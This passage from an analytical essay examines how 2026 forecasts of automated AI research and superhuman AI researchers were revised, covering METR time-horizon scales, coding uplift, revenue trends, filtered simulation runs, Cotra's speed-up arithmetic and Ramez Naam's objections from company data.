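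New models were part of the reason. The group added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to its data, and their results continued the fast growth since 2024. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That reduces the growth still needed by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new growth rate.

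Other changes came from the scale, as the group switched from TH1 to TH1.1. The group shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. It cited the new scale, new models and further analysis of old data, but did not say how much each contributed. The switch shortened METR's doubling time since 2023 by 21%, and since 2024 by 18%. Reducing 5.5 months by either percentage gives about 4.4 or 4.5 months, so as a rough estimate, the change of scale alone could explain all of Lifland's revision to the doubling time and about 70% of Kokotajlo's.

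The shorter doubling time on TH1.1 should bring the automated coder closer only if TH1.1 measures human working time more accurately than TH1 did. Suppose the milestone was ten doublings away on TH1 at 5.5 months each, or 55 months. If TH1.1 simply stretches the scale so that each TH1 doubling becomes 1.26 doublings, the milestone is now 12.6 doublings away at 4.4 months each, which is still about 55 months. The date moves only if forecasters keep the milestone at the same time horizon, which only a more accurate scale would justify.

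Kokotajlo also used Opus 4.6 to raise his forecast's starting level, to support a faster slope, and to justify a lower target. Each use is defensible, but if the model was unusually well suited to METR's tasks, as its results on the private tasks suggest, his forecast counted the same luck more than once.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised the estimate to 75%. They applied a single ratio to the whole timeline, so at 65% a takeoff set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The ratio depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%.

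### Coding uplift and revenue as new anchors

By August the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much horizon growth will speed up by itself. The group therefore added two other measures that it could extrapolate to the milestone.

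Coding uplift, its preferred one, is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

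$$\log_2(19) \times 5 \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

and gives a date of May 2028. The full simulation adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development and gives an earlier date.

No one knows today's uplift well. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The calculation gives May 2029 with an initial uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

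The staff surveys also suggest how fast uplift is growing. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the second survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. To correct for this, the group treated Mythos Preview as if it had come out later, when the trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Such adjustments let forecasters take a high score into account without adopting the growth rate it implies.

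Revenue is easier to measure but is less direct evidence of AI capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extrapolates from that trend and guesses how much revenue an automated coder would bring. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research, and the group expects growth to slow, so its central estimate was five- to sevenfold growth a year.

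| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April | August | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The August dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not made this assumption consistently before, so a small part of the change could come from another shift in the question being forecast.

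Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizon, uplift and revenue, which made him a little more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because one person guessed the inputs for all three and all three depend on the same few models. The group also acknowledges that it may have favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

### Filtering the simulation in November

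METR's study of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts far more than any single model had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the study to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This follows roughly from METR's findings that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, which give an AI-driven speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

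In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

The group filtered the old model instead of building a new one in a few days. The simulation runs many times, and each run draws its own values for the uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI improves at choosing good experiments. The group kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for reaching a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

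The group then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast became slower. Three invented runs illustrate why. All three match the November figure, and in each the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 grows at a constant rate.

| Run | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Speed-up in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
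| C | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Filtering on the November figure alone keeps all three runs, although their forecasts for the following May differ by a factor of five. Adding the May figure leaves only run B. The November figure fixed the size of the speed-up at that point, but its growth rate still depended on the model's assumptions. In the group's simulation, the runs that passed the November filter had typically been growing faster than the May figure allows, as run A does, probably because the expected speed-up in the simulation was so small that mostly the runs already growing rapidly could reach 1.7 in time.

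The estimate is also noisy, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Keeping only the simulation runs close to 1.7 leaves out that uncertainty and amounts to using a gain of 1. If the simulation's median had been 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and METR's range is treated as a 90% interval, the gain formula applied to logarithms gives about 0.4. The best estimate of the speed-up is then about 1.4. The median of 1.2 is an assumption, but the gain should be well below 1 for any forecast this confident, unless the forecaster no longer trusts it.

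It would be reasonable to distrust the filtered forecast, because a model that gave the outcome less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and the filter can only choose among futures the model already contains. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion, and they didn't rely on the filter alone.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation filtered on November only | February 2027 |
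| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid 2028 |

The forecasters all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The filtered median falls only three months after the post, so it will be one of the first of these forecasts to be tested.

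The speed of the reversal is a sign of how noisy this measure is. In August, uplift from AI was much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most of the other measures the group tracked. In November, the group put it five months ahead. The estimate changed mainly because a better-informed outside group had looked at the question, not because Anthropic's research had changed that much in under three months.

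### What a doubled pace would require

Cotra revised again the day after METR published. She worked backwards from the speed-up in progress to how much faster researchers would have to be working. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, the figure today would be nearer 10.

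Squaring also magnifies measurement error. If algorithms normally contribute half of all progress, doubling the pace requires a ninefold labour speed-up, but a pace of 1.4 times normal, METR's estimate when it included other developers' models, requires only a 3.2-fold one. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. But three months earlier, Kokotajlo's central estimate for coding, where AI should help most, was 2. The staff's figures rose from 4 in April to 12 in the autumn, so the excess over 1 again doubled roughly every three and a half months. If the two figures are comparable, the dispute is more about the level of uplift than about its growth.

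Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that "people are updating too quickly". Tadepalli's first objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, whereas compute for experiments is a likely driver. In Cotra's formula, twice the usual experimental compute would halve the required labour speed-up from 9 to 4.5. The second objection concerns the forecast of AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures authors gave a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's study is about automating AI research and provides no evidence on whether an automated researcher could quickly master fields where data are slow to collect, which is where many sceptics expect the delay.

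Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updates strongly towards early automation of AI research because AI is both closer to it than expected (a level shift) and approaching it faster (a slope change). Davidson updates only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other revisions from the same two weeks, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

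These forecasters' updates should not count as independent evidence. Cotra works at METR, though not on the Anthropic study. She thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift draws on a private estimate by Greenblatt. When they all shorten their timelines in the same month, much of their agreement comes from relying on the same study and on one another.

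### Naam's objection from company data

Ramez Naam objects to the starting level that benchmark forecasts assume. Forecasts of automated research are about real work, but benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. Naam calculates that on 1 September 2026 the extrapolated frontier could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Those ratios compare the strongest extrapolated model with whichever models the companies had measured. Matching the models reduces the ratios to the 33 and 41 mentioned earlier. On the same basis, the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times too high for both companies.

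Even the smallest of these ratios, about five doublings, means a delay of 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, as they do now, and of almost three years at the old pace of every seven months. The delay keeps growing if horizons on internal work also grow more slowly than on benchmarks, as OpenAI's did between June and October.

OpenAI's other figures partly support Naam. The report that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) subtitles "The jagged frontier" appeared on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A logistic curve through the 12-minute and 46% figures crosses a 50% success rate at a task length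 of about two hours, a twentieth of the work week in METR's update.

OpenAI had sounded more confident in September, when it announced in an earlier report with the same main title that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports can both be true, because the September claim is about what the system can do on suitable tasks under human direction, while the November figures are success rates without help across the tasks researchers actually had.

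Naam answers three replies from critics: the ECI may be a poor basis for the extrapolation, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible. The last could explain a good part of the gap at 80% reliability. Suppose nobody can finish 15% of internal tasks, perhaps because access or information is missing. An agent then needs to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With a typical success curve, that makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. A 33-fold gap at 80% reliability would shrink to about 7-fold.

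A changing mix of tasks could also hide growth. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of training-run checks and complex inference tasks, the success rate would be 52%. If they then trusted the agents more and raised the share of inference tasks to 70%, the rate would fall to 41% with no change in the models. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, so its internal horizon may understate their improvement.

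Greenblatt's estimates of time horizons in early 2026 varied widely with the type of task. Greenblatt thought horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap was not growing quickly. On large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, they were about 20 times longer, whereas Greenblatt had expected a factor of only four. Naam's ratios are far larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three, but they refer to 80% reliability, where impossible tasks have the most effect.

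Naam's objection applies most to forecasts that extrapolate a time horizon to predict a date, as the AI Futures Project's did in April. It applies less to the November revision, which started from a measured speed-up at Anthropic. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and criticises the company for redacting METR's most compelling evidence while OpenAI and Google publish more.
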